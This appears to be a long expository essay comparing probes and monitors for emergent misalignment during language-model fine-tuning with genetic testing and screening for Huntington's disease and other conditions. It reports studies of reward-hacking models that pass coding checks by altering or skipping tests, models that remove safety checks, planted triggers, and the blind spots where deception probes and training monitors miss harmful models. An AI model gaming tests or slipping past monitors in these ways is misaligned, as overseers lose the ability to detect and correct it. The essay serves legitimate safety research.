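The researchers also knew which latent to watch, because they had picked it out of 2.1 million by studying models that were already badly misaligned, with the same prompts that exposed the problem. A developer trying to catch an unfamiliar problem would have no such models or prompts. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues ranked the latents again using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona latent came 58th and three latents for sarcasm were also in the top 100, so someone reading down the list could have noticed a pattern. However, this ranking averaged over nine datasets that consisted entirely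 of bad examples. If only 5% of the examples were bad, the latent would presumably rank lower.

A second possible early warning came from a model that had learned reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how training scores the model instead of doing the task. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed automatic checks by altering or skipping them, or by writing in the expected results. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, but the toxic persona latent was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions, and less active than in the broadly misaligned models.

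The reward-hacking model did worse than the honest model on three other tests, however. These measured whether it confidently answered questions that needed tools it did not have, removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal, and made up facts about events after its training data ended. So the latent gave a signal before the main evaluation did, but not before the bad behaviour appeared, since other tests could already detect it. The latent was also an incomplete guide to that behaviour, because steering GPT-4o towards it made the model worse on the safety checks and the invented facts, but not on the questions about missing tools.

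In another set of experiments, the behaviour appeared without the signal. After five to ten steps of fine-tuning on ordinary human-written answers, GPT-4o gave some responses that the grading model marked as misaligned, while the toxic persona latent's activation stayed low. These models were also becoming incoherent, and Wang and colleagues think a different mechanism was responsible. A developer who monitored only this latent would still have missed the change.

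The paper itself lists as future research "whether this approach can identify misalignment issues before they manifest".

### Following single models through training

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, the Maryland team of Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), each with seven to nine billion weights. They saved a checkpoint every ten training steps and measured its activations and behaviour.

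Before fine-tuning, they computed a direction in each model for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Each direction is a difference of means, much like a persona vector. At every checkpoint k they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and averaged the activations, which gives a vector h̄ₖ. The drift along trait t, with direction dₜ, is then

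Δsₜ(k) = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · dₜ

where h̄₀ is the average before fine-tuning began. The seven values together form a drift vector. The researchers divide it by the length of h̄₀, because the typical size of activations differs greatly between models.

A random forest, which averages many decision trees, then uses the drift vector to estimate what share of the model's answers are misaligned. The alarm fires when the estimate exceeds 6%. To check the alarm, the team asked each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and had GPT-4o grade the answers. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its gradable answers were misaligned.

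The team calibrated the monitor on 48 training runs with four datasets and tested it on 36 runs with three others. Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of them (1.8%) and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. Simpler signals did worse. A single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% of dangerous checkpoints but wrongly flagged 25.5% of safe ones. The training loss, a measure of error that developers record anyway, missed 47% of dangerous checkpoints.

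These figures show that the monitor can tell whether a checkpoint is dangerous now. Whether it gives any warning is a separate matter. In 24 of the 36 test runs the model became dangerous at some point, and in 20 of those the alarm fired at or before the checkpoint where behaviour crossed the 6% line. But 16 of these 20 alarms came at that very checkpoint. The reported timings, combined with the breakdown of errors by model and dataset, give this picture:

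| When the alarm fired | Runs | Model and training data |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps before the crossing | 1 | Qwen, risky financial advice |
| 10 steps before | 3 | Llama, risky financial advice |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 | All four models |
| 10 steps after | 4 | Gemma, misleading professional advice (3); Qwen, risky financial advice (1) |

The internal signal's average lead over the behaviour was 0.4 steps and the median was zero, in runs of about 120 steps. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using the monitor, which takes little compute, to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioural test. They do not present it as consistent advance warning.

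All five of the monitor's false positives came from the four early alarms. Each of these checkpoints belonged to a run that became harmful soon afterwards, and none of the 12 runs that stayed harmless set off an alarm. Researchers who grade each checkpoint by the model's behaviour at that moment therefore count a correct early warning as a mistake.

Probably not all four are forecasts, though. The early alarms include every Llama run on financial advice, and the late ones include every Gemma run on misleading professional advice. This pattern suggests small calibration errors. The alarm will fire early if the monitor slightly overestimates misalignment for a particular combination of model and data, and late if it underestimates it.

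The experiment could also have missed an internal signal that came before the behaviour. With checkpoints ten steps apart, a signal that came five steps earlier would look simultaneous. The behavioural measure is also noisy because it uses only one answer to each question. If all 72 answers are gradable, five bad ones put a checkpoint over the threshold, and if the true rate were 6%, chance alone would typically shift the measured rate by nearly three percentage points. More fundamentally, the random forest learned to estimate the current rate of misalignment, not a later one. A monitor trained on later rates might do better. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that activations recorded before fine-tuning can predict later alignment scores, which suggests that activations contain information such a monitor could use.

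### Movement is not yet a warning

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations whether the data are good or bad, so an early internal change means little until it is compared with the change that harmless training produces. Nghiem and colleagues made this comparison by training each model once on dangerous answers to questions about extreme sports and once on sensible answers to the same questions. In Llama, the sensible training moved the activations 72% as far in the seven-trait space as the dangerous training did. Yet the models trained on sensible answers gave misaligned responses at most 0.5% of the time, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% for those trained on dangerous answers.

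Using all seven values, the monitor mostly distinguished the two cases, missing 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagging 0.9% of safe ones. Distance along the main direction of drift would have been a poor guide on its own, especially in long runs. When the team trained models on harmless instructions for 626 steps, an alarm based only on this distance flagged about 69% of the checkpoints.

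The timing also depended on the training method. The main experiment used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and the drift built up over roughly 60 steps. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the drift reached its full size within ten steps and no longer showed how far the run had progressed. Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints in these runs. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen, but recalibrating it on that model cut the misses to 16.4%.

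The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, because it measures change from a starting point. The Huntington's test, by contrast, needs no earlier sample from the same person.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for another internal sign of onset and did not find a dependable one. They started from a report by Turner and colleagues that the weights trained during fine-tuning change direction sharply at about the time misalignment sets in. To measure a turn at step t, they computed the cosine of the angle between v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t), where v(t) is the vector of trained weights at step t. The cosine is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions, and +1 if the weights turn back the way they came.

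The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again, and also tried the reverse order. A spike appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later phases the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the weight updates was no more informative.

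This is a negative result about weight changes in one model, so it counts against Turner and colleagues' proposed sign and only indirectly against probes that read activations. Rao and colleagues also found that a phase of training on good advice at first seemed to protect the model against later bad advice. They then noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones, and when they equalised the lengths, the model became misaligned again. This side finding applies more widely because researchers time an internal signal against a curve of measured behaviour, and here the difference in answer length had changed the shape of that curve.

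Fomin, David and LeVi's negative results concern a much shorter timescale, the moments before a single harmful action. They concluded that their probes responded to the situation a model was in rather than to what it was about to do. Similarly, at the 5% dose, the toxic persona latent may reflect something bad in the training data, which would be there whether or not the model ever misbehaved.

### Earlier than which test?

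A lead time depends on when the alarm fires and also on when the behaviour counts as having appeared. Let A be the training step at which the probe's alarm fires, and let B(E) be the step at which a behavioural evaluation E first crosses its threshold. Then

lead time = B(E) − A

A more sensitive evaluation crosses its threshold sooner, so B(E) falls and the lead time shrinks, even though neither the probe nor the model has changed. With a sensitive enough evaluation, the lead time could reach zero or become negative.

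One reason to expect this in language models is that, at any checkpoint, the same weights produce both the activations and the probabilities of the words that follow. A training step that shifts the activations will usually shift those probabilities too, if only slightly. So when an activation probe detects something "before the behaviour", the output has usually changed as well, but too little or too rarely for the evaluation to detect. Betley and colleagues relied on this when they tracked the probability of misaligned options as well as the number of misaligned answers.

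Evaluators can miss a tendency because they ask in the wrong format. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows this with training data similar to that in OpenAI's dose experiment. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. On the standard questions, the models gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. When the researchers asked for the answers in Python format, as Betley and colleagues had done, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code.

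A model trained on 5% bad data can therefore already misbehave in the right circumstances. Wang and colleagues mixed their insecure code with secure code rather than chat, so their 5% model may have been different. But if it had the same hidden tendency, the latent detected that tendency, and the signal appeared to come before the misbehaviour only because the test questions were asked in a form that did not elicit it.

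The cue doesn't have to be technical. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of the model's replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

A better test also overturned Betley and colleagues' finding that models trained on insecure code requested for teaching showed no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found significant misalignment when the questions included cues from the training prompts. On some questions asked in the Python format, misalignment peaked at a moderate share of insecure code and then declined as the share rose. This is another reason not to treat models trained on increasing shares of insecure code as if they were successive stages of one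 training run.

Evaluators can also miss a tendency because it rarely appears. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a preliminary study from Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of models, describes a small Llama model trained on medical advice of which 5% was bad. When asked what to do about a husband the user had had enough of, the model gave a harmful reply about 1 time in 10,000. At that rate, an evaluator who collected 1,000 replies would have about a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones and recording a score of 0%. The evaluator would need roughly 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

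Goodfire's remedy works on the model's output. Before it picks each word fragment, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The researchers compute these scores with the model from before the training and the model from after it, and exaggerate the difference:

amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

The constant α sets the strength of the exaggeration. With α at 0.3, the share of harmful replies rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30, so about 90 replies would give the same 95% chance of seeing a harmful one.

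Unlike in the dose experiments, Goodfire also applied the method to a single model during training. The model, a small version of OLMo 2, was undergoing reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. Before this phase, it refused a particular request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied about once in 100. When 5% of the training was complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied once in 25. A developer could have anticipated the change from the amplified model's outputs, without a probe.

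The OLMo result comes from only one prompt, and many of the replies counted as harmful were merely rude remarks about a birthday party. Amplification also exaggerates how often a behaviour occurs in the model people will use, and Goodfire warns against using it to estimate frequency. It may also bring out tendencies that further training would never have strengthened. But the same objection applies to a latent that rises at a 5% dose, so amplification is a fair baseline for a probe to beat.

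OpenAI's data contain a simpler example. As the share of insecure code in the training set increased, the model's tendency to write insecure code rose above its baseline before its broad misalignment score did. A company that fine-tunes a model to write software would probably test its code before testing it for broad misalignment.

The genetic test for Huntington's disease does not depend on the comparison in the same way. Looking for early brain changes would greatly shorten the test's lead but could not eliminate it, because the mutation comes before all of those changes. A model's activations do not precede its output by any comparable margin.

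Probes may still have an advantage in the search for unknown problems. Dubiński and colleagues had to imitate the bad training data to expose the hidden misalignment, which they could do because they had chosen the data. A developer with millions of mixed examples would not know which ones to imitate. But the toxic persona latent rose on OpenAI's standard questions, which contained no such cue. If the latent behaves the same way at low doses in other models, a developer could use it to learn that a search is worthwhile before anyone knows which questions would expose the problem.

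Nghiem and colleagues' monitor is also cheaper to run at each checkpoint than the behavioural test, because it needs only the activations for 115 prompts, while the test has to generate full answers and use a second model to grade them. Calibrating the monitor is expensive, because it requires dozens of training runs with behavioural tests throughout, but a developer can spread that cost over later runs of the same kind. Suppose a company can afford the full behavioural test only at the end of a 120-step run, and the model becomes dangerous at step 40. An alarm at step 40 would come no earlier than a behavioural test run at every checkpoint would, but it would come 80 steps before the test the company actually planned to run.

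## How much a positive or a negative result tells you

When a probe flags a model, the developer has to decide how much to trust the result. That depends on the probe's error rates and on how common misalignment is among the models it checks. Doctors face the same question with every test, but for Huntington's disease they can usually answer it easily, because most people who take the test already know that their risk is high.

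Bayes' rule gives the calculation. As before, p is the share of cases that have the condition, s is the share of those that the test flags, and f is the share of unaffected cases that it wrongly flags. Out of all cases, p · s are true positives and (1 − p) · f are false positives. The share of positive results that are true, called the positive predictive value, is therefore

p · s / (p · s + (1 − p) · f)

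Before the test, the odds of having the condition are p to 1 − p, and a positive result multiplies them by s / f. If s is 98% and f is 2%, the multiplier is 49 for everyone. A positive result therefore turns even odds into 49 to 1, but odds of 1 to 999 into only about 1 to 20.

### Starting from even odds

The child of someone with Huntington's disease has a 50% risk of inheriting it before testing, so even a mediocre test would be informative. If a hypothetical laboratory wrongly reported an expanded repeat in 1 in 1,000 people who did not have one, 99.9% of its positive results for people at 50% risk would be right. A grandchild whose parent has not taken the test has a 25% risk, and 99.7% of positive results for people at that risk would be right.

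A positive result is less decisive about which band a person belongs to. Hensman Moss and colleagues describe a 39-year-old man whose grandmother had 39 repeats. He took the test before starting a family and learned that he had 40, just inside the band where illness is certain. Guidelines accept an error of one repeat in either direction at that length. He is almost certainly a carrier, but the result is weaker evidence that he belongs in the higher band.

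Few people who get tested because of their family history and test positive have a repeat count close to the cutoff. In *Characterization of a Large Group of Individuals with Huntington Disease*, 223 of the 248 relatives who had chosen testing and carried an expansion had 40 repeats or more.

### Expansions in people with no family history

Hospitals increasingly sequence whole genomes for other reasons, and some of those genomes contain an expanded repeat that nobody was looking for. *Increased frequency of repeat expansion mutations across different populations* (Ibañez, Jadhav and colleagues, 2024) examined 82,176 genomes from British and American medical research programmes, excluding people with neurological disease, and found 40 or more repeats in 1 person in 4,109. Drawing on that work, Hensman Moss and colleagues put the frequency of 36–39 repeats at about 1 in 702.

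Other estimates for the 36–39 band are higher. Lee and colleagues estimated 1 in 417 from a mathematical model of how repeat lengths are distributed. Sundblom, Niemelä and colleagues (2020), in *High frequency of intermediary alleles in the HTT gene in Northern Sweden*, found 30 people with 36–39 repeats among 7,379, or about 1 in 250, and only two with 40 or more. Another 6.8% had 27–35 repeats, which puts only later generations at risk.

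So an expansion found by chance means something different from one found in an affected family. On the figures of 1 in 702 and 1 in 4,109, only about 15% of people with 36 or more repeats are in the band of certain illness, compared with 90% of the tested relatives. If a share q of those in the 36–39 band eventually fall ill, the overall risk for someone with a chance finding is

0.15 + 0.85 · q

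Clinics put the risk for carriers of 38 repeats at about 30% by age 70. If q is 30%, the overall risk is about 40%, and most of these people would stay well. The true risk for the band is probably lower, because most carriers have fewer than 38 repeats. In *Huntington disease reduced penetrance alleles occur at high frequency*, 13 of the 15 people in the band had 36 or 37. On the other hand, Ibañez and colleagues excluded neurological patients, which removed some people who were already ill, so 15% is somewhat too low. Lee and colleagues' estimates imply 22%.

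Laboratory errors also matter more when few people have the condition. If the imaginary laboratory that wrongly flags 1 person in 1,000 tested the general population, only about 20% of its reports of 40 or more repeats would be correct. A second test by another method can correct most such mistakes, and Hensman Moss and colleagues say that sequencing results still need this confirmation. But retesting cannot show whether someone with a correctly measured count of 37 will become ill.

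Even 40 repeats or more, the range in which illness is considered certain, may be less certain to cause illness outside affected families. Of the 20 people whom Ibañez and colleagues found in this range, 12 had exactly 40 repeats. From this the team calculated that 2.3 people per 100,000 should be ill with a 40-repeat expansion, about three times the 0.72 per 100,000 that clinicians know of. Either doctors are missing most of these patients or some carriers of 40 repeats never develop the disease, and we can't tell which from the genomes alone.

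### The same sum for a probe

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. In their test, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, because the team had chosen most of the training data to cause misalignment. The table keeps these error rates fixed and varies only the share of checkpoints that are dangerous.

| Dangerous checkpoints | Alarms that are true | Clear results that are wrong |
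|---|---|---|
| 46% | 98% | 1 in 65 |
| 10% | 85% | 1 in 490 |
| 1% | 33% | 1 in 5,400 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 1 in 54,000 |

If 1% of checkpoints had latent misalignment, a developer who checked 10,000 would get about 98 true alarms and 198 false ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the developer does after an alarm. If an alarm only prompts a fuller behavioural test, being right one time in three may be good enough.

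The true value of p for commercial fine-tuning is unknown. A developer can raise p by checking only selected models, such as those trained on data that nobody has reviewed. Genetic testing uses family history for the same purpose, to pick out people for whom a positive result is likely to be true.

The error rates are uncertain. The 468 checkpoints came from 36 training runs, and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are almost the same model, so they provide much less evidence than 468 separate models would. Nghiem and colleagues allowed for this and put the false positive rate between 0.4% and 4.4%, with 95% confidence. At a base rate of 1%, the share of alarms that are true could therefore be from 18% to 71%.

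The dependence between checkpoints also affects how often a harmless run sets off a false alarm. None of the 12 harmless test runs did, although a run with 13 checkpoints would have a 23% chance of at least one if false alarms at different checkpoints were independent. The sample is small, though, and if one harmless run in five set off an alarm, 12 runs would still produce none about 7% of the time. All 12 runs also used sequences of numbers as training data, which is unlike most of what companies train on.

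The statistical method also made a large difference. The 2.0% comes from a random forest. Gradient boosting, a closely related method, used the same seven measurements and missed almost as few dangerous checkpoints, but it wrongly flagged 11.6% of safe ones. If 1% of checkpoints were dangerous, only 8% of its alarms would be true.

### A real tendency that never shows

A positive result can correctly identify a condition that would never have harmed the person. Doctors call this overdiagnosis. It differs from a false positive, in which the person doesn't have the condition.

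Ibañez and colleagues found an expansion in C9orf72, a gene linked to motor neurone disease, in 1 person in 839. It was the most common of the dominantly inherited expansions they studied. According to *Genetic testing for monogenic forms of motor neuron disease/amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, at most about 33% of carriers in the general population develop motor neurone disease or the related dementia. If a health service tested everyone for the expansion, at least two-thirds of its correct positive results would go to people who would never get either illness. For another gene, FUS, that share would be about 80%.

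Sundblom and colleagues worked with coded samples and did not inform carriers. Their participants had given blood for research, mostly on heart disease, and had not asked about Huntington's. The team judged that the one possible benefit of telling carriers, more choice when having children, did not outweigh the distress of unsolicited news.

A model would be overdiagnosed if a probe detected a real tendency that would never have appeared in use. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to sort invoices, and a probe correctly detects that it would give dangerous advice to people in distress. If the model only ever processes invoices, delaying its release prevents no harm. The same is true of a model with a planted trigger that no user ever types. A tendency can also be real at one checkpoint and disappear later because the remaining training data are good.

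Doctors can rarely tell which patients they have overdiagnosed, because they cannot observe the same person both with and without treatment. A developer, however, can keep a copy of a flagged model and continue to test or train it in isolation. Researchers could therefore measure how often the tendencies that probes correctly detect would never have led to misaligned behavior, although the result would hold only for the kinds of use they simulated.

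### One patient and millions of conversations

Penetrance describes what happens to people who each live once. A carrier with a 30% risk has a 70% chance of never becoming ill. A popular model runs millions of times with the same weights, so even a very small chance of harm per use can become near certainty overall. If the harmful behaviour has probability r on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n uses is

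1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears once in a million uses, an evaluator who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. The chance that it appears at least once in public use is 63% after a million uses and above 99.99% after ten million, when about ten occurrences are expected.

In this respect a widely used model is more like a population of carriers than a single patient. Among a million people, about 1,200 would have the C9orf72 expansion, and up to 400 of them would develop the disease. Any one carrier will probably stay well, but the health service can be sure it will have patients to treat. For the same reason, a developer cannot dismiss a disposition just because it is unlikely to show in any one conversation.

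Doctors state penetrance up to an age, such as 50% by age 70. An equivalent figure for a model would need to specify the number and kind of uses, because real uses are not independent and their risk varies. Most may carry no risk while a few carry a great deal, and a behaviour whose trigger never occurs has a probability of zero however often the model runs. Severity also matters, since deleting a hospital's records ten times in ten million conversations is much worse than giving ten rude replies.

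Heavy use therefore makes overdiagnosis less likely. A weak tendency that might never show in the invoice model would probably show in a public chatbot.

It also changes what counts as a safe result. Nghiem and colleagues still labelled a rate of 6% misaligned answers safe. At that rate, ten million similar conversations would contain 600,000 misaligned answers. Their test questions were more provocative than ordinary requests, so the rate in use would presumably be much lower. But the label is the same for a model that misbehaves in 5% of answers as for one that does so once in a million or never. A developer with millions of users therefore cannot use a monitor calibrated to that threshold to tell whether a model's rate is low enough.

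### What a clear result leaves open

When dangerous checkpoints are rare, clear results look very reliable in the last column of the table, mostly because of that rarity. If 0.1% of checkpoints are dangerous, a probe that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9% of the time. A better measure is the factor by which a clear result multiplies the odds of danger, (1 − s) / (1 − f), which is about 1/54 for this monitor.

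That reduction depends on the miss rate staying at 1.8%. In the runs that trained all of a model's weights, the monitor missed more than a fifth of dangerous checkpoints, so a clear result lowered the odds less than fivefold. On the 14-billion-weight Qwen model before recalibration, a clear result provided no useful evidence.

The monitor also needs enough examples of dangerous training. When the researchers calibrated it without any of the datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed a dataset about extreme sports, it missed 68%. For a kind of misalignment that nobody has seen before, a developer has no examples and would not know the miss rate.

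A clear genetic result can also mislead if the family has a different disease. Ibañez and colleagues note that the C9orf72 expansion sometimes causes an illness that looks like Huntington's. If a grandparent had that illness, the grandchildren could learn nothing about their real risk from a normal huntingtin gene. The 39-year-old man's grandmother had been diagnosed by observation alone. The family had her diagnosis confirmed by a genetic test before he took his own, so he knew that the laboratory would test the right gene.

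Probes for deception may have a blind spot of this kind. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* compares two models that were hostile to users on one narrow topic and behaved almost identically. The first model's activations showed a conflict between the hostile answer and what the model represented as helpful. The second model's activations showed no such conflict, as if it sincerely held a harmful belief. A probe for dangerous intent, applied to the middle layers, flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second only 21%. It flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time, so its results gave no reason to think the second model was more dangerous than the original.

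The experiment used small models and a single artificial task, and the paper does not present them as truly misaligned. Calling one of them a sincere believer is an interpretation of its activations. The paper also includes a proof that no efficient probe can do better than guessing when the behaviour's triggers are as hard to predict as the output of a secure cipher. The author acknowledges that nobody knows whether real models reach that level of complexity. The experiment is better evidence that such a gap can exist than of how many models it would affect.

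Even a small gap in what the probe can detect would limit how much a clear result reassures. Suppose 1% of models are harmful, and a fifth of those look the same as safe models to the probe. If the probe had the monitor's error rates on the rest, the risk after a clear result would be about 1 in 460, compared with 1 in 5,400 without the gap. Improving the probe's accuracy on the models it can already detect would hardly reduce this risk, since nearly all of it comes from the models it can't detect.

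Both hostile models were easy to catch by asking about the right topic. The probe would give false reassurance if testers used it in place of behavioural tests, or shortened those tests because it had found nothing.

### Which models count as affected

Every figure for s, f and p assumes that someone has sorted the cases into affected and unaffected. Doctors find this hard in borderline cases. *Huntingtin CAG repeat size variations below the Huntington's disease threshold* reports three people aged 47 to 67 with 36–39 repeats and no diagnosis of Huntington's, but adds that the original examinations could have missed slight symptoms. Sorting language models is more uncertain still, because researchers disagree about which behaviours count as misaligned.

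Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce a benchmark called EMERGE that replaces the usual single score with eight. It covers deception, discrimination, sycophancy, hallucination, abusive content, hostility to humans, dangerous content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its 3,202 test items compare each model before and after fine-tuning. If r₀ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r₁ the rate after, the score is

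(r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

This score is the increase in bad behaviour from fine-tuning, divided by the largest increase possible. For example, if deceptive answers rise from 60% to 76%, the score is 16/40, or 0.4.

The definition is meant to exclude harm within the subject of the training data. A model trained on bad medical advice does not count as emergently misaligned for giving more of it, though patients who relied on that model would probably want it counted as affected.

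The team fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and also tested them with the eight questions that Betley's group introduced and many later studies use. The single score from those questions correlated well (0.84) with the overall amount of change but poorly predicted which behaviours had changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single scores, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

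A model could also change even if it scored zero on the standard questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but the score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Training on one set of faulty mathematics answers also produced a zero, but the score for deception rose by 0.31. If a probe had flagged those models, researchers who relied on the standard questions would have recorded false alarms, although the same flags could have been correct under labels based on deception or discrimination.

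EMERGE has its own weaknesses. Language models do the grading, and only one person checked a sample of their judgments. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Some behaviours depend on knowledge, so a model that has only become less competent can look more misaligned. Domingues and colleagues say this may have happened with the model that had the highest overall score, which also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability.

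Nghiem and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the method of measurement. A different grading model gave all 36 runs the same label, dangerous or safe. The monitor also agreed with a separate score, based on 140 questions covering seven traits, on what was dangerous or safe 96.4% of the time. This is reassuring for the runs they studied, many of which ended with high rates of misalignment. But in the EMERGE results, models with the same single score differed most in their behaviour when that score was low or moderate, the range where an early warning would have to work.

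## When early detection has changed the outcome in medicine

For several inherited diseases, doctors have shown that intervening before symptoms appear works better than intervening afterward. Nobody has yet shown this for Huntington's disease, although one experimental treatment has come closer than any before it.

### What a screening programme needs

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, by James Wilson of the British Ministry of Health and Gunnar Jungner, a Swedish clinical chemist. Health services still use its ten criteria as a starting point when they decide whether to screen for a disease. Five of them concern treatment and timing:

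- Doctors have an accepted treatment for people with recognised disease.
- Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available.
- The disease has a recognisable latent or early symptomatic stage.
- Doctors understand the natural history of the disease, including how the latent stage turns into declared disease.
- Doctors agree on whom to treat as patients.

Wilson and Jungner thought that the ability to treat the condition was perhaps the most important criterion for screening. Huntington's disease has a long latent stage and an excellent test, but it does not meet this criterion. It would also be hard to agree on whether to treat people with 36 to 39 repeats. However, the criteria were written for programmes that seek out people who have not asked for a test. Failing them is a reason not to screen everyone for Huntington's disease, but a clinic can still test an adult who wants to know.

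Screening may not help even when a disease has an accepted treatment. In medicine, G in the earlier formula is E − T, where E is the benefit of treating someone before symptoms appear and T is the benefit of treating the same person afterward. If a drug cured a disease equally well at any stage, G would be zero, and patients could safely wait until they felt ill.

### Ten more years of knowing

Early detection can seem to lengthen life when it only moves the diagnosis earlier. Suppose a disease causes symptoms at age 50 and death at 65. A patient diagnosed when symptoms appear survives for 15 years after diagnosis. If a test finds the disease at 40 and nothing else changes, the patient survives for 25 years after diagnosis but still dies at 65.

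This is lead-time bias, and it can make statistics look spectacular. If a hospital had 100 such patients and reported how many were alive 20 years after diagnosis, the test would raise the figure from 0% to 100%. Now suppose that early treatment really does postpone death, to 68. Survival after diagnosis rises by 13 years, of which ten are lead time and three are extra life. In general,

measured gain in survival = lead time + years of life gained

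Researchers avoid lead-time bias by measuring time from a date that the test doesn't affect, such as birth or the day a trial assigned each person to a group. Judging a probe by its lead time can introduce the same bias, because an earlier alarm increases the lead time even if the first harmful answer still comes at the same step.

### Phenylketonuria and spinal muscular atrophy

Babies with phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most dietary protein. They usually seem healthy at birth, but phenylalanine builds up in the blood and damages the developing brain. Without treatment, most develop severe intellectual disability.

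In 1953 Horst Bickel, John Gerrard and Evelyn Hickmans reported in *The Lancet* on their treatment of a two-year-old girl in Birmingham who could not stand, walk or talk. On a diet low in phenylalanine, she learned to crawl and to stand. The doctors then added phenylalanine to her food without telling her mother, and she lost much of this progress. The experiment would not pass an ethics committee today, but it was good evidence that the diet had caused her improvement. She remained severely disabled, because most of the damage had happened before the diet began.

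Doctors therefore needed to find affected babies within days. In 1963 Robert Guthrie and Ada Susi published a test that used a spot of dried blood from a newborn's heel. It was cheap enough to use on every baby, although only about 1 in 10,000 had the disease. In a 1977 study, Dobson, Williamson and colleagues examined 111 four-year-olds whom American clinics had treated early and found that their average IQ was in the normal range. No trial had randomly left some babies untreated, but the contrast with earlier generations was too large for chance or better schooling to explain.

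Screening also did some harm. In the early years, doctors had a good test and an effective treatment but had not fully worked out which babies to treat. They put some babies on the strict diet who had only a mild form of raised phenylalanine that needed no treatment. Too little phenylalanine can stunt growth and damage the brain.

Spinal muscular atrophy is a closer comparison with Huntington's disease because it also kills nerve cells. The cells that control muscles die because affected babies lack a working copy of the SMN1 gene. These babies depend on a similar gene, SMN2, which produces only a little of the protein they need. The number of SMN2 copies varies from person to person, and babies with two usually have the severe form, in which they never learn to sit. The drug nusinersen, which doctors inject into the spinal fluid, makes SMN2 produce more working protein.

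Two trials show how much timing matters. Finkel, Mercuri and colleagues reported the first in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017. They randomly assigned 122 babies with two copies of SMN2 who already had symptoms to nusinersen or a sham procedure. By the end, 61% of the treated babies were alive without permanent ventilation, compared with 32% of the others. Even so, only six of the 73 treated babies whom the researchers could assess had learned to sit.

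The second trial, NURTURE, gave nusinersen to 25 babies who had the genetic diagnosis but no symptoms. All had their first dose by six weeks. De Vivo, Bertini and colleagues published interim results in 2019, when the children's median age was just under three. All 25 were alive without permanent ventilation, all could sit, and 22 could walk unaided.

NURTURE had no untreated group, and ten of its babies had three copies of SMN2, so some of them might have learned to sit without treatment. The other 15 had two copies, like the babies in the first trial, and all 15 learned to sit. They had longer to learn, since the first trial followed babies for only about a year, but that cannot explain much of the difference because babies with the severe form don't learn to sit later without treatment. Lead-time bias cannot explain it either, because the researchers counted children who could sit or walk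 at a given age, not years since diagnosis.

### Surgery before cancer

Women who inherit a harmful variant in BRCA1 or BRCA2 have a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In a 2017 *JAMA* study that followed nearly 10,000 carriers, Kuchenbaecker, Hopper and colleagues estimated the risk of breast cancer by age 80 at 72% for BRCA1 and 69% for BRCA2. For ovarian cancer, the figures were 44% and 17%. Carriers can have frequent scans, or surgery to remove the breasts, or the ovaries and fallopian tubes, before cancer appears.

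In a 2010 *JAMA* study of 2,482 carriers, Domchek, Friebel and colleagues compared those who chose surgery with those who did not. None of the 247 women who had their breasts removed developed breast cancer during the study, while 98 of the 1,372 who kept them did. Among women who had their ovaries removed, 3% died of any cause during the study, compared with 10% of those who kept them.

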